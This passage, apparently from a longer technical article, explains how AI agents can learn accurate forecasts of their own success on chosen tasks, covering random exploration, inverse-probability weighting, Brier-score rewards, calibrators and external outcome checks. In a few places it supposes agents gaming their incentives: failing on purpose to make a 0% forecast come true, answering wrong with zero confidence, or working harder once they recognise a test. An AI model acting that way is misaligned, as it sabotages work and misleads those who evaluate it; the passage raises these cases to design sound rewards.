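The improvement depended on rewarding accurate forecasts. On recorded online-shopping tasks, training without that reward left AUROC at 0.56, compared with 0.86 for training with a standard version of it. Extra practice at a job may therefore barely improve an agent's forecasts if the training rewards only how well it does the job.

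Hathidara assigned all the tasks, so the training data included failures on tasks that a well-calibrated agent would have declined. An agent trained only on tasks it had accepted would see fewer of those failures as its forecasts improved, and would get no results from tasks it wrongly declined.

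## Ways to make chosen experience informative

An agent can find out about the tasks it declines by attempting a few of them at random. The agent in the earlier example received 800 tasks, attempted 400 and succeeded at 216. Suppose it also attempts each declined task with 5% probability, making 20 extra attempts and succeeding at 6. Each extra attempt represents 1/0.05 = 20 declined tasks, so the agent estimates that it would have succeeded at 6 × 20 = 120 of the 400 declined tasks. Its estimated success rate over all 800 tasks is therefore (216 + 120)/800 = 42%, which it couldn't have estimated from its original 400 attempts alone.

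Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Let qᵢ be the chance that the agent attempts task i, let aᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ be the outcome. The estimated success rate over N tasks is

(1/N) Σ aᵢ yᵢ / qᵢ.

If the agent has a 5% chance of attempting a task, that task gets a weight of 20 when the agent attempts it and 0 otherwise, so its average weight is 1. Tasks that the agent always attempts have a weight of 1.

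### What random attempts cost

If the true success rate on the declined tasks is 0.3, each random attempt loses 0.4 on average at stakes of +1 and −1. Twenty attempts therefore cost 8. The standard error of the observed rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

so the agent learns only that the true rate is probably between 0.1 and 0.5. That is usually enough to decide whether to keep declining, because more than half of the 20 attempts would succeed less than 2% of the time. Halving the standard error would take 80 attempts and cost 32.

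If the true rate is 0.6, as it was for family C, the 20 attempts gain 4 on average, and there is about a 75% chance that more than half of them succeed. The agent could then start accepting these tasks, which would earn it about 80 per batch.

Unequal weights make the estimate less stable. Suppose an agent declines 400 tasks, 100 with forecasts just below the cut-off and 300 with forecasts far below it. The agent might sensibly try 20% of the first group (20 tasks) and 1% of the second (3 tasks). But each outcome in the second group represents 100 tasks, so one success there raises the estimated success rate for all 400 by 0.25.

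The agent can also adjust the share it tries as it learns. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, used a procedure from apple-tasting theory to label words in text, for example as names of people. A cheap rule labelled each word, and a classifier predicted whether a human expert would disagree. If the classifier predicted agreement, nobody asked the expert, so nobody discovered its mistakes. The procedure sometimes overrode that prediction and asked anyway, with probability

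√((m + 1) / t),

where m is the number of mistakes found so far and t the number of cases on record. After 100 cases, this is 10% with no known mistakes and 20% with three. In tests with a simulated expert, the whole system needed far fewer expert labels than asking about every word, with similar or better accuracy. The drawback for an agent whose abilities change is that the share keeps shrinking. After 10,000 cases without a mistake it is 1%, so the agent would be slow to notice that it had become able to do tasks it used to fail.

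Random attempts at declined tasks don't remove the hot stove effect from results the agent already has. When early results in a log influenced later choices, Nie and colleagues suggest estimating success from separate results that played no part in those choices. They also propose a method that estimates the true averages by finding the values that best explain the results, given the choices those results led to. In their experiments, the second method reduced the bias and the overall error.

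### When nobody drew lots

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an online lender in Spain that had approved 1,967 small loans at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the lender chose to make, so the lender's ordinary records made the pool of applicants look much safer than it was.

Most lenders have no random loans, so analysts estimate each applicant's chance of approval and weight the approved loans accordingly. When checked against the random loans here, estimates of a model's AUROC from approved loans alone were off by about 0.12. Weighting didn't reduce the error, which was then 0.13. Weighting can make approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants count for more, but it can't provide results for kinds of applicant that the lender never approved. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by randomly assigning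 results to rejected applicants, using default probabilities from a scoring model. That worked because the scores were reasonably accurate, which a lender can't check without random loans.

Estimated weights also fail if the chooser used information that the analyst lacks. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* simulated medical testing that depended partly on a hidden factor, which led a model trained on the tested patients to rank patients the wrong way round. Weights based on the recorded information made no difference, but including the hidden factor raised AUROC to 0.64. An agent that chooses tasks at random avoids this problem if it records the exact probability of each attempt at the time.

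The assumption of no hidden information is sometimes reasonable. In Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), *Hiring as Exploration*, recruiters at a large company chose whom to interview mostly from résumés, which the researchers also had. Using weights, the researchers estimated that 10% of the applicants the recruiters picked would join the company, compared with 32% for an algorithm that picked the applicants with the best predictions and 27% for one that added a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm with the bonus gave up some immediate success to learn about applicants unlike those the company usually interviewed.

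### Tasks too dangerous to try

The expected loss from random attempts depends on how much each failure loses. If each failure loses 100 instead of 1, the same 20 attempts at a success rate of 0.3 lose about 1,400 on average. For tasks like changing a live medical system, the right chance of a random attempt may be zero. Weighting then can't help, because no finite weight makes up for a task that the agent never tries. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that human decisions often create such gaps, and that learning across them requires strong assumptions.

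The agent can learn from trying dangerous tasks on a copy of the system, if the copy behaves like the original. It can also learn from trying them under a supervisor who can stop it, if it counts every intervention as a failure.

Experts can also supply a judgment in place of an outcome. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) similarly uses experts' guesses to evaluate, as a separate group, neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to know how they would otherwise have fared. Such judgments are useful when experts have seen similar cases turn out badly. If experts have always avoided those cases,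 their agreement may only reflect a shared, untested belief.

### Scoring the forecast behind the decision

An agent should record its forecast before each attempt and score that forecast once the outcome is known. This costs almost nothing and prevents the error made by Jehiel's investors, who judged old projects by new impressions. A common score is the squared error, (p − y)², also called the Brier score. If the true chance of success is s, its average is

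(p − s)² + s(1 − s),

which is lowest when the agent forecasts s. The agent therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on a task, accepts it, lowers the forecast to 0.3 when the work goes badly, and then fails. The first forecast has a squared error of 0.64, and the second has 0.09. The second forecast matters for deciding when to give up, but an agent scored only on its later forecasts could seem well calibrated while continuing to accept tasks it will fail.

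Scoring forecasts doesn't work if the agent can make its own forecast come true. An agent rewarded mainly for accuracy could forecast a 0% chance of success and then fail on purpose.

### Tasks that somebody else assigns

Someone other than the agent can draw test tasks at random from the incoming work and require the agent to attempt them. The agent still states its forecast and whether it would have accepted the task. Suppose that, of 100 such tasks, it would have accepted 50, of which 27 succeed, and declined 50, of which 15 succeed. The success rates are 54% and 30%, so the agent seems to succeed 24 percentage points more often on tasks it would have accepted, with a standard error of about 10. The employer in the earlier example couldn't make this comparison.

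At stakes of +1 and −1, the agent loses a total of 20 on average on the 50 tasks it would have declined. In return, the test measures both how well the agent chooses and how accurate its forecasts are below the cut-off.

A test on chosen cases can be badly misleading. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, a lender tested its model on past borrowers it had approved and estimated a default rate of about 1% among the applicants the model would accept. Among new applicants, the rate was 21%.

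Assigned tasks have to resemble the agent's real work. If a manager picks the hardest problems as a test, the agent will look worse than it is. The results will also be misleading if the agent recognises the test and works harder on it. A much higher success rate on assigned tasks than on similar tasks in ordinary work would be one warning sign of this.

### Borrowing other agents' outcomes

Agents with different cut-offs can fill gaps in each other's records. Suppose a dispatcher assigns tasks at random to two agents of equal ability. The strict agent accepts 40% of its tasks and succeeds at 60% of those. The lenient agent accepts 60% and succeeds at 50%. If the lenient agent accepts everything the strict one would, its success rate on the extra tasks is

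(0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3.

The strict agent is therefore right to decline them at stakes of +1 and −1. Neither agent learns anything about the 40% of tasks that both decline.

A comparison of strict and lenient agents needs random assignment, because otherwise the lenient agent might have received easier tasks. Li and colleagues used such a comparison to test whether a company's recruiters could spot talent that résumés didn't show. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. The strict recruiters' picks did no better than the lenient recruiters' picks, which suggests that the recruiters weren't spotting such talent.

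Outcomes transfer more easily from one agent to another in hiring or lending than in software work. Whether a borrower repays depends mainly on the borrower, not the loan officer, while whether a bug gets fixed also depends on the programmer. An agent that treats a stronger agent's outcomes as its own will therefore overestimate itself. It can check by comparing results on tasks that both have attempted, but a gap of 15 points on easy tasks may be larger or smaller on hard ones. The same caution applies when a new version of a model is given its predecessor's log.

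### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Developers can also train a model to forecast better. Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the model's stated confidence c:

reward = y − (c − y)².

A confident correct answer scores 1, and a confident wrong one scores −1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating a confidence of c = p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

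Two similar rewards lack this property. If developers reward only accurate confidence, the model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score causes a related problem, even if they also reward correctness. A model that states its confidence honestly would earn 0 for an answer it knows is wrong, but −0.19 on average for one with an even chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out more generally which rewards a model can exploit this way.

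Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were hard to answer with confidence. The table compares the two rewards on questions of this type and on average over six other question sets.

| | Accuracy, trained type | Calibration error, trained type | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
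| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy, but the error was still large on unfamiliar ones. In a similar comparison on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 without the new reward and 0.10 with it. A separate model trained to predict the first model's mistakes did almost as well on familiar questions, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning from outcomes, in whatever form.

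The model stated its confidence after answering, so this method doesn't directly train the forecast an agent needs when deciding whether to start. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds confidence stated during the reasoning, which still comes after the work has begun. Hathidara's household agent came closer, since it gave its first forecast with its first action, before seeing any result. In one check before training, it gave 64 tasks the same forecast of 0.50. Training raised the AUROC of these first forecasts from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

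That experiment also shows that correcting one set of forecasts can distort another. The agent forecast its success at every step. Failed attempts lasted longer, so although 20% of attempts succeeded, only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Training lowered the forecasts towards that 6%. In two of the four versions, the forecasts over the first three steps averaged about 0.1, half the true success rate. An agent that used those forecasts to choose its tasks would decline too many.

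### How researchers selected the training tasks

Researchers, not the agent, chose the tasks in these experiments, so the researchers' selection can introduce its own bias. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems that another model, LLaMA-8B, solved no more than 70% of the time. An easy-looking problem that survived this filter was probably harder than it looked. Training on such problems should make forecasts of success too low for easy-looking problems, although the researchers didn't measure this effect separately.

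Hathidara trained the agent on 45 tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. Choosing such tasks makes training more efficient, because comparing successes with failures on the same task gives the model a clear signal. But this choice leaves out the tasks that the agent always completes, which it should accept, and those it never completes, which it should decline. These should be the easiest decisions, but a forecaster trained this way gets little practice at them. Developers could include a random sample of all tasks and weight it as before.

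### Calibrators for finished work

A separate program can estimate from how the agent worked whether an attempt succeeded. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, computed 48 features from the probabilities a model gave to the words it produced. The features included how the model's confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and its level at the start and end. A logistic regression used the features to estimate the chance of success.

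Judging an attempt as a whole avoids having to infer its chance of success from confidence in each step. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and any error makes the task fail, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The real chance may differ because steps depend on each other and agents can recover from mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that developers often can't check forecasts for individual steps because they don't know whether an intermediate step was right.

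The table compares an agent's own stated confidence with the better of two versions of the calibrator.

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calibrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

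On the hardest benchmark, the calibrator corrected the overall level of the forecasts but hardly improved their ranking. The levels also didn't transfer well to new tasks. A calibrator trained on another reasoning test, MMLU-Pro, ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam just as well as one trained on that exam, but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. A sample of outcomes from the new tasks could correct this error. Transfer worked best between similar tasks. Training on seven benchmarks at once gave an error of 0.12 on an eighth, GAIA, slightly better than training on GAIA itself.

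Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared Zhang and colleagues' calibrator with ones that read a model's internal activations, using three small open models and three kinds of coding task. In all nine combinations of model and task, an activation-based method ranked attempts best. For the largest model on database queries, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for Zhang and colleagues' calibrator. A simpler method based on word probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.006 in one test, but its AUROC was 0.48, so it had learned the overall success rate but nothing about individual tasks.

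These calibrators need a finished attempt, so they can help an agent decide whether to submit its work or ask for a review, but not whether to start a task. The researchers assigned all the tasks, so they didn't test a calibrator fitted only to tasks that an agent had chosen.

### Who checks the outcome

All these remedies depend on knowing whether each attempt succeeded. An agent's own opinion isn't good enough, so the check has to come from something the agent doesn't control, such as hidden tests, a customer's acceptance or the repayment of a loan. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic checking could destabilise training. Mammen and colleagues chose coding tasks so that they could check the results by running the code, but still had to discard 19 database tasks with faulty reference answers.

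Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge and found that it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. That may not be accurate enough for hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of its tasks and a judge is right 90% of the time about both successes and failures. The recorded success rate is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%,

nearly three times the true rate, and only about a third of the attempts that the judge passes are real successes. A longer log doesn't reduce this error. People can correct it by checking a random sample of the judge's passes and failures and weighting the results, just as the agent does with random attempts.

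Without such a correction, exploration can make an agent more overconfident. Suppose the agent that tries 20 declined tasks relies on a checker that passes all successes and half of the failures. If the agent's true success rate is 0.3, its recorded rate averages 0.65. If it then accepts all 400 of these tasks, it loses 160 per batch.
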